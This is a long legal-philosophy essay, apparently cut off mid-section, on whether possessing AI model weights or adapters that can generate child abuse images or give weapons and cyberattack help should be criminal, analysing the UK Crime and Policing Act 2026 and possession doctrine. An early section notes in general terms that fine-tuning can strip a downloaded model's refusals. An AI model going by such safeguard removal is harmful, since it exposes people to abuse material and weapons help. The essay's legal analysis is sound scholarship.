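# Should Possessing AI Model Weights That Can Produce Prohibited Material Ever Be a Crime?

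## Model weights and how possession offences work

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over many examples, and they then determine how the model responds to a user's input. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines. Others publish them, and anyone with a copy can run the model. People can use some published models to produce illegal images or get serious help with weapons and cyberattacks, and lawmakers have begun to ask whether merely possessing such a file should be a crime.

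Criminal law already punishes people for possessing certain drugs, certain weapons and images of child sexual abuse, often regardless of what they intended to do with them. Whether it should also punish people for possessing model weights depends partly on technical facts about the files and partly on what possession means in law.

### What a weights file is

The weights matter most to someone who wants to run or change a model. A developer also needs training data and an architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers combine. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses the term "open-weight" rather than "open source" for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and train further, because many releases hold back the training data or the full code. A possessor rarely needs these, because the weights and a program to load them are usually enough.

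To run a model locally, the user downloads the weights file, loads it and types a request, known as a prompt. The computer then does a long series of calculations on the prompt and the weights to produce text or an image. Somebody who opens the weights file directly sees only numbers. Small models run on a home computer, but people generally rent machines in a data centre to run the largest ones.

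The developer sees none of this, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in a 2024 report. A hospital or bank can therefore use the model without sending confidential data to anyone, but the developer cannot notice misuse. The developer also cannot take the model back. A hosting site may delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep sharing them, including over file-sharing networks that no single party controls.

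Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. It can add an ability, such as fluency in a language that the original training barely covered, and it takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. An adapter is a small, separate file of extra weights that does a similar job. It does nothing on its own, but changes what a larger model produces when the user loads the two together. Because the adapter is a separate file, a person can possess one whose whole purpose is criminal alongside a general model that thousands of people use for ordinary work.

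Developers usually train their models to refuse certain requests. In a downloaded copy, those refusals are a product of the weights, like everything else the model has learned, and further training can remove them. People who do this can then distribute the altered copy, so later recipients can get a model without safeguards with no effort. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users did so while fine-tuning a model for something harmless, and they note that standard tests often miss the change. Legislators drafting an offence aimed at models stripped of safeguards would have to account for holders who do not know that they have one.

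With a hosted model, the weights stay on the company's computers. Users send prompts through a website or a programming interface and get answers back. Users sometimes get round a hosted model's safeguards too, but the company can watch for this and cut off their access.

### What "prohibited" output means

A model can produce material that is illegal to possess. The main example is the CSA image, the UK's legal term for an image of child sexual abuse, which covers more than photographs. Under the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, prosecutors in England and Wales can prosecute a picture as a photograph if it would look like one when printed, whether it came from a camera or an AI model. A separate offence covers some drawings, cartoons and computer-made pictures that don't look like photographs. The crime is complete once a model has produced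 such an image, even if nobody does anything further with it.

Help with a weapon or a cyberattack is different because in many places it is legal to possess a description of a laboratory technique or a piece of attack code. The danger comes from what someone may later do with it. Criminal law theorists call this remote harm, meaning harm that follows only if someone makes a further choice to cause it. Remote harm can still be grave. Özcan and colleagues describe a broad consensus, in an international scientific report of January 2025, that future models would very probably give significant help to motivated users of average expertise, in fields from new pathogens to automated cyberattacks.

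The distinction between the two is not absolute, because English law also makes it a crime to possess some information, including any item that contains advice on sexually abusing children (a "paedophile manual"). Even where the output is an illegal image, the weights are one step removed from it, because somebody still has to decide to ask for the image. A biological attack requires several more steps after the request, including getting materials, doing skilled work and deciding to release the result.

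### Control and awareness

A possession offence makes it a crime to have a thing, whether or not anyone uses it. Such offences are common. Flanders (2019), in *"Actual" and "Constructive" Possession in Alaska*, quotes the legal scholar Markus Dubber, who counted at least 153 of them in New York law and traced one in five of the state's prison and jail sentences in 1998 to a possession offence.

Possession offences are also slightly odd. Criminal law ordinarily punishes people for what they do, or for failing to do what the law requires, and having something is not obviously either. The Model Penal Code, a template from the American Law Institute that many US states have drawn on, addresses this in § 2.01(4) (reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong). Under that section, possession counts as an act if the person knowingly obtained or received the thing, or knew they controlled it for long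 enough to get rid of it. The second condition matters for computer files, because someone who finds an unwanted file on a laptop has not committed the act until they have had a fair chance to delete it.

A person can know they have an object without knowing what it is. Hawaii has the same rule in nearly the same words, and the official commentary in Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Voluntary act includes possession* limits the required knowledge to the object itself. Knowledge of the object's qualities belongs to the fault element, the state of mind that makes the possessor blameworthy. In gun cases, Hawaii's courts therefore require that the defendant knew he had the object, but accept recklessness about whether it was a firearm. The model jury instruction in New Jersey Courts' *Possession* (2018) is stricter, because under it a person who doesn't know an item's character does not possess it.

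English law is closer to Hawaii's. In *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018), police had found an abuse video in a password-protected part of a man's phone. He said he had received it unrequested through a messaging app and had not watched it. The Court of Appeal held that possession required him to have been able to access the file and to have known that he had an image or group of images, but not to have known what they showed. He could rely on his ignorance of the content only through the statutory defences, which he had to prove. The judges relied partly on an earlier case about a man with a bag of DVDs who said he did not know what was on them.

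This test is broad when applied to weights. Someone who downloads a folder of forty adapters to try out, without checking what each one is for, would possess all forty. But the same court had earlier held that a person does not possess deleted images he cannot recover, and the same should apply to deleted weights.

Control does not require having the thing to hand. A buyer who has paid for drugs and received the key to the locker where they lie may possess them before ever opening the door, and lawyers call this constructive possession. How far it stretches is the subject of Flanders's article, which starts from the worry of an Alaskan judge, David Mannheimer, that juries might convict people merely for knowing about a thing and being able to reach it. On that footing children would possess the beer in their parents' refrigerator, and shoppers everything on the shelves. Flanders proposes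 that the missing element is authority, in the sense of a right over the thing or the place where it is, or at least a claim that others would recognise. (The buyer of a stolen gun has no legal right to it, yet it is "his" in the sense that counts.)

This seems the right test for weights too. In mid-2025, one public repository held more than 200,000 text-generation models. Anyone with an internet connection could download them, but it would be absurd to say that everyone possessed them. By the same reasoning, a person who keeps a model on a rented server does possess it, because the account and its contents are theirs to use.

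### Querying a hosted model

On ordinary principles, someone who only sends prompts to a hosted model does not possess the model. The nearest decided cases concern websites. In *People v Kent* (2012), a New York Court of Appeals case, a college professor had viewed abuse images online. His browser had stored a copy of one page, and there was no evidence that he knew. The court reversed his convictions for that page, holding that possession requires some act of control beyond viewing, such as saving, printing or downloading. It upheld his convictions for a video and for images that he had downloaded and later deleted.

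Prosecutors had argued for a broader theory before the Oregon Supreme Court in *State v. Barger* (2011). They said that a person who calls up an image on a computer already controls it, because the computer lets them save, print or email it. The court rejected this and compared the internet user to a museum visitor looking at pictures. The argument would be even weaker against the user of a hosted model, who has no button for saving the weights and ordinarily no access to them.

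Legislatures can criminalise accessing child pornography without broadening the meaning of "possess". In 2008 Congress extended the federal offence to anyone who "knowingly accesses with intent to view" it. Three months after the Oregon ruling, the state's Senate passed a bill that expressly covered online access, according to the Oregon Legislature's news release *Child pornography bill closes loophole, sets absolute ban on viewing* (2011).

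The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence of possessing a CSA image-generator and defines the forbidden "thing" to include a service. In the House of Lords debate of 2 March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones welcomed the wording as a way to reach those who provide the infrastructure (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). It is much less clear whether someone who only subscribes to a service "possesses" it, and a court could reasonably say no.

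Users can still be liable for the output. English courts have held that causing an image to appear on one's own screen amounts to "making" it. A person who uses a hosted model to generate a child sexual abuse image can therefore be guilty of a serious offence without possessing any model.

### Possessing, making, supplying and using

Making a model means training it, or adapting an existing one by fine-tuning. Supplying means passing it to someone else, and using means running it. One person may do all of these, but the law can punish any of them without the others. Under the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply a tool that creates fake intimate images of people, but not to possess one. For tools that create CSA images, possession is an offence too. Parliament evidently thought that possession needed its own justification.

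Using a model to create CSA images is already a crime in the UK, as is possessing the images. An offence of possessing the weights therefore matters mainly when prosecutors find a model but cannot prove that anyone has used it to make anything illegal. Four hypothetical people show how different those cases can be.

- A has an unmodified, general-purpose image model. With some effort a person could make it produce CSA images, but A has not tried.
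- B has an image model that somebody fine-tuned on lawful adult pornography. It is better than A's at sexual images in general, and B uses it for lawful ones.
- C has an adapter that somebody made in order to produce CSA images. C has produced none.
- D has a capable open-weight language model without its safeguards, which could seriously help with making a pathogen or mounting a cyberattack.

Suppose each of them deliberately downloaded the file and keeps it on a home computer. All four then possess it under § 2.01(4), so the doctrine of possession does not distinguish between them. Any law that treats them differently has to rely on something else, such as the model's purpose, its capabilities, or its holder's knowledge and intent. Only C certainly has a purpose-made model, meaning a model or adapter that somebody made or modified to produce prohibited material. A's model is merely capable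 of producing it. Lord Clement-Jones complained in the same Lords debate that the UK bill "remains silent on general-purpose models", meaning that it covers C but not A. D's case is harder to place, since people strip safeguards for research as well as for crime.

There are three main positions on what the law should do. The first is that possessing weights should be a crime only if the prosecution proves further intent, meaning an intention to use them to commit another crime. Without that proof, none of the four would be guilty. The second would ban possession of models and adapters made specifically to produce CSA images, which would cover C and is meant to exclude the other three. The third would control possession of any model above a capability threshold, a level of measured ability to help cause a catastrophe, and would apply to D regardless of intent.

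## The case against punishing possession without a further criminal intent

The view that possessing weights should be a crime only with proof of a further intent comes from an older argument about guns, drugs and terrorist equipment. Andrew Ashworth, then a professor of English law at Oxford, set out that argument in a 2011 article on possession offences that aim to prevent a risk of serious harm. He concluded that many of these offences are unfair, but excepted those that require proof of a further intent and those that punish failing to keep a dangerous object safe.

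The harm from weights is remote, as it is with most things that legislatures ban. In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, the American philosopher Husak gives radioactive material as one of the few exceptions, because it is harmful to have around whatever the owner intends to do with it.

### The trouble with bare possession

Under the Model Penal Code's rule on possession, a person can commit an offense just by keeping something. But a failure to act is normally a crime only for someone who had a duty to act, as parents have a duty to feed their children, so a legislature has to explain why the possessor should have got rid of the thing. That is easy to explain for C, who has an adapter made to produce CSA images. It is harder for A, who has the same general image model as many designers and hobbyists, because the only reason to make A delete it would be what someone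 else might do with a copy.

Possession offences also tend to contain a presumption of guilt. Legislators ban lock picks because they suspect that people who carry them mean to break in somewhere, and a bare possession offence lets a court convict on that suspicion without proof. The theorist George Fletcher objected to such offences on this ground. Some statutes let defendants clear themselves by proving an innocent purpose, but this reverse burden leaves the presumption in place. Husak points out that in drug cases prosecutors typically have to prove that the defendant knew he had a drug, but not that he was at fault with respect to the harm the law exists to prevent. A weights offence that required only knowledge of the file would work the same way. Someone who knew exactly what a stripped language model can do could be convicted even if he kept it to test a hospital's defences.

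If A does not intend to produce illegal images, A's possession of the model is at most a very weak form of endangerment. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, distinguishes attacks, which are actions intended to harm, from endangerment, in which someone creates a risk of harm as a side effect of doing something else. Without that intention, A's possession is not an attack. A legislature might still want to punish it for creating a risk, as the criminal law punishes drunk driving even when nobody is hit. But a drunk driver's car can hit someone without the driver making any further decision, while A's model cannot produce an illegal image until A, or somebody else with access to the computer, decides to ask for one.

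Ashworth also found particular problems in sentencing. A judge sentencing a dangerous driver can consider the speed, the road and the near misses, but a judge sentencing a possessor may have little to consider except the object and the worst thing anyone could do with it. English courts have long held that a person can be guilty of possessing a gun without knowing what sort of gun it is, and in *R v Howells* (1977) the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who believed his revolver was an antique. Moderate fines were not unusual then. Parliament has since set a five-year minimum sentence for possessing many kinds of prohibited firearm, which judges can avoid only in exceptional circumstances. If judges sentenced D on similar lines, the sentence would reflect a pandemic that D may never have thought about.

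In a later book, Ashworth argued that no court should imprison anyone without proof of fault. Simester (2014) finds this convincing in the review *Positive Obligations in Criminal Law by Andrew Ashworth*. He repeats a good argument of Ashworth's against relaxing the rule to protect the public. The public perhaps needs protection from killings most of all, yet nobody proposes to remove the requirement of a guilty mind from the law of homicide. This does not settle D's case, because someone who knowingly keeps a model that could help cause a catastrophe is not blameless in the way that the man with the "antique" revolver arguably was. But it does suggest that the size of the possible catastrophe can't replace proof of D's state of mind.

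Most of these objections do not apply to Ashworth's two exceptions, because each makes some wrong by the possessor part of the offence. Someone who has a crowbar and means to burgle a house with it has already made a criminal choice, which the prosecution must prove. A gun owner who leaves a loaded gun in an unlocked car has been careless, whatever a thief goes on to do. As described, none of A to D intends a crime, so the exception for further intent does not cover them. Careless storage could matter for D, since a thief might want the stripped model, but the offence would then be the carelessness, which D could avoid by locking the file away.

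### Answering for a choice that nobody has made yet

Ashworth's objections leave open when, if ever, a harm that depends on a later choice can count against someone now. Andrew Simester (the reviewer just mentioned) and Andreas von Hirsch offer an answer in their 2011 book *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs*. *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (Ferzan 2013) examines the book at length.

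Simester and von Hirsch start from the usual method, in which a legislature weighs the gravity and likelihood of the eventual harm against the value of the conduct and the loss of liberty, then checks that the ban would not infringe rights such as privacy or free expression. They think this is not enough when the harm is remote, because liberty is only one factor and the method does not settle how much it should count. Applied to D's model, the method would quickly favor a ban. Even a tiny chance of a pandemic outweighs one person's interest in keeping one file, and by that reasoning it would also outweigh a biologist's interest in keeping a textbook.

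So they add a requirement of fair imputation, which means the person must be properly answerable for the later harm. If someone else will make the later choice, the person must have what they call normative involvement in it. Advocating the crime or advising someone on how to commit it counts, but merely doing something that others may imitate does not. *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms* applies the same idea to begging. On the "broken windows" theory, begging makes a street look unpoliced and so attracts criminals, but it would be unfair to punish the beggar for what those criminals choose to do.

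Simester and von Hirsch propose a "core function" test for products. Cars have legitimate uses and military flamethrowers do not, so a person who supplies a flamethrower is involved in what the buyer does with it. In borderline cases they would also require the supplier to intend a criminal use. The test works well for people who supply models. Whoever gave C the adapter is involved in the images C might make, but whoever published the general image models that A and B have is not involved in what A and B might make. A supplier of D's language model is probably a borderline case, because both researchers and criminals want models without safeguards.

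But C has not supplied anything to anyone, and the choice that matters is C's own. Simester and von Hirsch separately object that forbidding harmless conduct because the person may later be tempted into something harmful treats an adult like a child who "lacks the insight or self-control to resist the later temptation". The core function test is therefore harder to apply to C than it first seems. They hold that supplying a thing has a meaning, as a way of facilitating its use, and perhaps downloading a thing with only one use has a similar meaning, which might extend the test to C. But the meaning of a download depends on what the person wants the file for, so the argument would again depend on intention.

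Ferzan thinks the objection about children applies too broadly, because it also covers people who intend a crime. If Bob buys a crowbar intending to burgle a house, he can still change his mind, so punishing him at this stage would also treat him like a child. She and Larry Alexander argue that the state should not punish Bob yet, because punishment rests on a prediction as long as he can prevent the harm simply by deciding not to cause it. Simons points out in *Retributivism Refined* that this demanding view would also spare a driver who takes a blind curve at high speed, so long as he confidently believes that he can stop in time.

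Ferzan would still let the police stop Bob, since he can hardly complain if others take his stated plan seriously. That works fairly well for crowbars but less well for weights, because C could download another copy an hour after the police deleted the first, and stopping C for good might mean supervising C's computers for years. A short sentence could easily be less intrusive. Ferzan is right that we are predicting both when we rely on a decision someone has made, since he may go back on it, and when we guess at a decision he may make one day. But only in the second case is there no criminal choice to punish.

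### How much risk, and how near

Husak comes at the problem from the other direction. Courts and legislatures have built up limits on the crimes of attempt, conspiracy and solicitation, and he argues that there is no good reason to exempt simple possession from them. He finds five:

- The eventual harm must be something that it would be a crime to cause on purpose. Husak rejects the argument that drugs should be illegal because they make people lazy, since laziness is not a crime.
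- The person must be highly culpable in relation to that harm. For attempt, conspiracy and solicitation the Model Penal Code requires purpose.
- The conduct must really increase the risk, and a defendant should be able to show that in his case it did not.
- The conduct must be close enough to the harm. Ordering a disguise for a robbery is too early.
- The person must not have given up. Husak is more tentative about this one, but thinks that someone who picks up an illegal weapon in order to hand it to the police should not be guilty of possessing it.

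Douglas Husak's 2008 book *Overcriminalization* uses a shorter list of conditions for offences of risk. The risk must be substantial, the ban must reduce it, the harm must be one that the state could punish people for causing directly and on purpose, and the offender must have some culpability for that harm.

All four possessors pass the first of the five tests, since making CSA images, releasing a pathogen and attacking a computer network are all serious crimes. None has begun such a crime, so none has anything to abandon, and only the other three tests distinguish between them.

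| | Fault about the eventual harm | Does keeping the file raise the risk? | What would still have to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: general image model | None | Hardly | A decision, and some effort |
| B: model fine-tuned on adult pornography | None | Unclear without evidence | A decision, and perhaps some effort |
| C: purpose-made adapter | Unproven | Probably | A decision |
| D: language model without safeguards | Unproven | Depends on D's skills and access to others | A decision; for a pathogen, also materials and laboratory work |

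C is uncomfortably close to the harm. Husak explains the requirement of closeness partly by the precautions that people can still take. Many people who get drunk in a bar call a taxi, so a law against getting drunk in bars would punish people who were never going to drive. C has no similar precaution to take, and avoids a serious crime only by deciding not to type the request. Anyone who defends C therefore has to rely on the test of culpability rather than closeness.

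D's case is the reverse, at least for biological weapons. The harm could be enormous, but it is many steps away, and D may be unable to take most of them. A cyberattack may require far fewer steps.

Even if nobody has a legitimate interest in owning C's adapter, the state would still have to justify punishing people for having it. In *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?*, a review of Husak's 2008 book, Green recounts the example of a state that makes it a crime to eat doughnuts. People have only a minor interest in eating doughnuts, but they have a major interest in not being punished for it, and the state has to justify overriding that as well. C's interest in staying out of prison is as great as anyone's. Still, the argument only shows that the state needs a strong reason, and preventing images of child abuse is a far stronger reason than preventing obesity.

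Principles like these may also restrain legislatures less than they appear to. *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* argues that new British terrorism and money-laundering offences are compatible with Husak's constraints if the offences are understood as protecting the vulnerability of potential victims. The same could happen with weights. If legislators described the harm of D's model as the insecurity everyone else feels while people like D have one, possession would no longer be remote from the harm. Husak's tests therefore constrain a legislature only if it describes the harm narrowly and honestly.

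### Offences that require a further intent

Several existing laws already do what Ashworth recommends. Under § 5.06 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits a misdemeanour who "possesses any instrument of crime with purpose to employ it criminally". An instrument of crime includes "anything specially made or specially adapted for criminal use", which describes C's adapter well. It also includes things that criminals commonly use, if the circumstances do not rule out an unlawful purpose. A's general model would probably be neither. (For firearms and other weapons, the section goes on to presume the criminal purpose in many cases, so even a model offence of this type has the old presumption creeping back in.)

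Section 6 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006 applies to anyone who has "in his possession or under his control any article for use in" fraud. The section does not mention intention, but Parliament expected the courts to require it, as they had for a similar offence in an older statute. In *R v Ellames* (1974), which concerned the older offence, the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended someone to use the article in a future crime, but need not prove which crime. The Fraud Act defines "article" to include any program or data in electronic form. Weights are data, so a person who keeps a language model in order to write fraudulent emails could already be guilty.

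Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar definition, which covers, among others, a person who obtains an article "intending to use it to commit, or to assist in the commission of" a hacking offence. Suppose D downloaded the language model for legitimate security work and decided a year later to use it to attack a former employer. D had no criminal intention when obtaining the file, so this part of section 3A would not apply, but an offence of possession with intent would.

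A weights offence on this pattern might read:

> A person commits an offence if the person possesses model weights, knows that they can be used to commit or help commit a listed offence, and intends to use them, or intends another person to use them, for that purpose.

The list would include making CSA images, serious computer misuse and developing biological or chemical weapons. "Model weights" would include adapters. The prosecution would have to prove every part, and the statute should state that a model's capability is not by itself proof of intention. Husak's fifth principle also suggests a defence for a person who gave up the plan and deleted the file before the police became involved.

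Prosecutors could prove the intention much as they do in fraud cases. Strong evidence would include a message from the defendant telling a friend what the model is for, written plans, or a payment for help in getting a criminal result. In D's case, they might find purchases of laboratory equipment or a list of targets. The nature of the file would also be evidence. A jury that learned C had searched for, chosen and kept a purpose-made adapter could reasonably infer that C meant to use it. If courts followed *Ellames*, the prosecution would not have to show when C meant to use it or for what image.

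Requiring proof of intent is less of an obstacle to prosecution than it sounds, because a jury can infer intent from the circumstances of possession. That inference is strong when someone deliberately sought out an adapter that can produce prohibited material and has no other explanation for having it, but weak when someone downloaded forty adapters at once without reading the descriptions, or was a researcher building a filter to detect them. Courts ought to acquit people in those last two positions. The hard case is someone who knew what the adapter was, downloaded it out of curiosity and had not decided what to do with it. Under the draft offence, a jury that believed this account would acquit.

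### What attempt and conspiracy already cover

Some critics oppose creating even this offence, arguing that existing crimes already cover the dangerous cases. If C agrees with a friend to make CSA images, both are guilty of conspiracy. A person who gives C the adapter, believing that C will use it, may be guilty of assisting the crime. If C asks the model for such images and it fails to produce them, C should be guilty of an attempt. *Criminalizing Endangerment*, another of Duff's essays, describes attempts as "attacks that fail", which fits C's failed request.

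How much attempt law leaves uncovered depends on the country. The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" towards the crime, and possessing materials specially designed for the crime can count as one if it strongly confirms the person's purpose. An American state that follows the Code could therefore convict C of an attempt before C had typed anything, given good evidence of intention. English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and the courts have sometimes applied this strictly. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a man had entered a school with a knife, rope and masking tape in his bag. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil. On that reasoning, having an adapter on a hard drive is also only preparation.

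In England, then, the law leaves a gap between C's decision to make an image and C's first request, which may last a minute or a year. Whether the gap is worth filling depends on what evidence the police are likely to find. A record of earlier requests would prove an attempt or a completed offence, so the prosecution would not need a new crime. The draft offence would help only where C has stated an intention, or the circumstances make it plain, and there is no trace of C having acted on it. There are probably few such cases, but there will be some, and the people in them are dangerous enough that it seems perverse to make the police wait for a first request.

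The gap is even smaller for D. Under the UK's Terrorism Act 2006, a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism and does anything to prepare for them can go to prison for life. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act covers much of the rest. A British offence of possessing a dangerous language model with intent would mostly repeat these laws. Its main use would be against someone who planned a cyberattack for money or revenge and had obtained the model innocently.

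Ashworth's remarks on attempt are in tension with his exception for further intent. In a passage that Ferzan quotes, he objected to convicting people of an attempt for any act done with a criminal intention, partly because this "would deny people the opportunity to change their mind". Possession with intent can be such an act. The two positions are easier to reconcile if possession with intent is a lesser crime with a lesser sentence. A conviction for an attempt condemns someone for trying to commit the full offence, whereas § 5.06 makes possession with intent a misdemeanour, and section 3A carries at most two years in prison. A weights offence should stay at about that level. If its maximum sentence approached the one for making CSA images, C could be punished almost as severely as someone who had made them, without having had the chance to change their mind.

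### When breaking the rule is the wrong

The best reply to Ashworth, which took Duff more than one attempt to get right, accepts that much possession is harmless but argues that the state may sometimes punish it anyway. In a 2002 article, Duff considered people who break a safety rule because they trust their own skill. He argued that such a person is arrogant even if he is in fact safe, because he claims to decide for himself something that he, "like the rest of us, should not trust himself to decide". Ferzan replies that some people, such as an expert diver who ignores a "no diving" sign, do know they are safe. The diver is also not charged with arrogance, and it is unclear why arrogance should make him guilty of the offence he is charged with.

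Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, give a better version, which drops the claim that everyone who breaks such a rule endangers others. Their example is the legal alcohol limit for drivers. Some people can drive safely above the limit, and a few of them know it, so it would be false to call every driver above it dangerous. The state may still set a limit, because advice to "drink only what you can handle" would fail with drivers who overrate their ability, and because a clear limit is easier to enforce. Once the state has a fair and useful rule, citizens owe it to one another to follow it. The state may therefore convict a safe driver who ignores the limit for breaking that duty.

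A legislature has to justify a rule before it can treat a breach as a wrong and consider making it a crime. It must show that the rule would prevent harm efficiently without placing unreasonable burdens on people, including those who would have acted safely without it. In Duff and Marshall's example, a person who keeps a gun without a licence may be as careful as any licence holder, and may know it, but has still broken a rule that exists for good reason.

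This is a serious answer to Ashworth because it removes the presumption of guilt. A court can convict the unlicensed gun owner without supposing that he meant to shoot anyone. The argument fits some of the four possessors much better than others. A rule against A's general model would burden many people who use such models for ordinary work, and it is hard to see how a legislature could call that reasonable. B's case is similar, though the rule would burden fewer people. A legislature could require a licence for models like D's that exceed a capability threshold, and make it available to hospitals and security researchers. Someone who knowingly kept such a model without applying for a licence would then be in the same position as the gun owner. C's adapter would have few lawful uses to license. A simple ban would burden hardly anyone with a lawful purpose, apart from investigators and people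 who build detection tools, and a legislature could exempt them.

Duff and Marshall argue only that there is a reason to criminalise, which other reasons may outweigh. A state might prefer a civil penalty, like those that German law reserves for minor regulatory breaches. They would generally require the possessor to have been at least negligent about the fact that he was breaking the rule. They also set aside whether the risk that a person will himself go on to cause harm is a good reason to criminalise what he does now, which is the question C raises. Duff is also wary of new offences in general, and complains in *A Criminal Law for Citizens* that the courts already convict too many people who should not be criminally liable.

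The argument's biggest limit is that it supports only modest punishment. Duff and Marshall insist that a driver convicted of exceeding the alcohol limit is guilty only of exceeding it, and that the sentence should not assume he was unfit to drive unless the prosecution has proved it. By the same reasoning, D's crime would be keeping a listed model without a licence, and a fine or a short sentence would be about right. Ashworth's complaint about long sentences still applies. The argument could support a modest penalty for C as well, but most people who want to punish C do not think that C's offence resembles a missing licence. To justify a heavier penalty without proof that C meant to use the adapter, they need to show that having it is wrong in a way that having a gun without a licence is not.

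## The case for banning models made to produce child abuse images

The UK has already passed a ban on purpose-made models, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the possessor meant to use one. The section's supporters, mainly ministers and child-protection charities, talked about what offenders were doing and what the police could not do about it. They did not set out to answer Ashworth, but some of what they said bears on why having such a model might be wrong in itself.

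### What supporters say

AI-made images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in the UK, but the models offenders had fine-tuned to make them were not. The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* presents the new offence as a way to close that gap. Jess Phillips, a Home Office minister, made the same case in April 2025 to the committee of MPs examining the bill. She also told them that offenders were selling the models to one another and making "significant profits", according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *Crime and Policing Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*.

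Harriet Cross, speaking for the Conservative Opposition, also supported the clause, calling it "a proactive step taken against emerging threats". The next clause extended the existing offence of possessing a paedophile manual to guides on making abuse images with AI. She said it made no sense to prosecute people for owning instructions on how to groom a child but not for owning detailed instructions on how to make these images. By the same reasoning, if owning the guide is a crime, it would be odd to let people own a model that makes the images for them.

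Supporters stress that real children are involved. The Home Office says offenders train some of these models on large collections of existing abuse images, and others on the likeness of one particular child, who may be someone they know. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to get them removed, found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Phillips credited the charity and the NSPCC with campaigning for the change. She warned MPs that it is very easy to think an image causes no real problems because the child in it is not real. The Home Office also says that offenders use generated images to groom and blackmail children, and that the number of these images could make it harder to identify children who need help.

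Supporters also assume that a model made for this purpose has no lawful use apart from work such as testing, which the Act provides for separately. They want the police to be able to act when they find the model, even if they find no image.

An image being illegal does not show that the tool for making it should be, since people make illegal images with ordinary cameras. But English law does ban some tools. Under the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981, it is a crime to have, without lawful authority or excuse, a thing that you know was specially designed or adapted for making counterfeit banknotes. The prosecution does not have to prove that you meant to print any. So section 72 is less novel than its critics sometimes suggest. However, the 1981 Act sets a maximum sentence of two years for this offence and ten years for someone who also intends that he or somebody else will use the equipment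 to make counterfeits, whereas section 72 has a single offence for both.

C could also use the adapter lawfully, because a fine-tuned model usually keeps most of the original's abilities. C could load it and ask for a picture of a lighthouse, for example. But C has no lawful reason to prefer it to the general model that anyone can download. This shows that a ban would place almost no burden on people, which matters a good deal on Duff and Marshall's account of when the state may make a rule, but it does not show that C has wronged anybody.

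It is reasonable to want to act early, and this is a reason to have some offence that applies before the first image exists. Both a ban on these models and an offence of possession with intent would do that, but they differ in what the police must be able to prove.

I think the involvement of real children is by far the most important argument for a ban because, unlike the others, it does not depend on predicting what the possessor will do.

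A woman whose childhood abuser took pictures of her that still circulate has a complaint against a stranger who keeps a model built to produce more. She has that complaint even if he never runs the model, much as she would if he kept the original photographs. Supporters of a ban can therefore point to a wrong to a particular person, which they could not do by comparing the model to an unlicensed gun. But this argument does not cover every model. Section 72 treats an adapter made using only drawings of invented children in the same way as one that reproduces a named victim.

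### What the section forbids

Section 72 inserts a new section 46A into the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The new section covers anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply a "CSA image-generator". It doesn't cover using one, presumably because existing law already does.

A CSA image-generator is a thing "made or adapted for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of, CSA images". The word "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Weights are information in electronic form, so both whole models and adapters can qualify. Because the definition says "includes", it probably also covers physical equipment set up for the purpose. Cross praised the definition as deliberately broad and said this would stop offenders from escaping on technical arguments.

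Without the words about facilitating, a defendant could have argued that an adapter does not create images, because it produces nothing by itself. But those words also extend the offence beyond models. A folder of innocent photographs that somebody collected and labelled as training material might count. On a literal reading, a written guide might count too, since it is information in electronic form that somebody wrote to help people create the images. Parliament dealt with guides in the separate offence that Cross was discussing, which has a maximum sentence of three years. A court should hesitate before letting a prosecutor charge the owner of a guide under section 46A, where the maximum is five.

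The offence's five-year maximum is the same as the English maximum for possessing an indecent photograph of a child, and half the maximum for making one. That seems suitable for a tool that produces such photographs. It seems less suitable for a tool that produces only the drawings and cartoons that English law calls prohibited images, because the maximum for possessing one of those is three years. Someone with an adapter for drawings could face a longer sentence than someone with the drawings. The Scottish version of the offence, in section 74 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has the same list of acts and the same maximum, but it avoids this problem because it covers only tools for indecent photographs and images that look like photographs.

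Offenders in England and Wales who are sentenced to at least twelve months in prison go on the sex offenders' register. The offence also covers acts by British nationals and companies abroad. The Act removes a defence that the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives to trafficking victims who were forced to commit a crime. Cross thought this was right because offenders might falsely claim to be victims. But it is hard on a real victim forced to look after a gang's computers, who would have to rely on the narrower defence of duress.

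None of this had taken effect by 25 August 2026, when the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked section 72 and its Scottish and Northern Irish counterparts as prospective. Nobody could have been prosecuted under them by then. The Secretary of State decides when most of the Act comes into force. When the offence begins, it will apply to people who downloaded a model years earlier and still have it, because possession continues for as long as they keep the file. Those who follow the news will have had plenty of warning.

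### Which models count

The phrase "made or adapted for use for" appears in an older English law, the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which forbids people to carry offensive weapons in public without a good reason. The Act defines an offensive weapon as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury to the person", or one that the person carrying it intends to use in that way. In *R v Simpson* (1983) the Court of Appeal held that a flick knife is made for causing injury. A kitchen knife is not, so the prosecution has to prove that the person carrying it meant to hurt someone with it.

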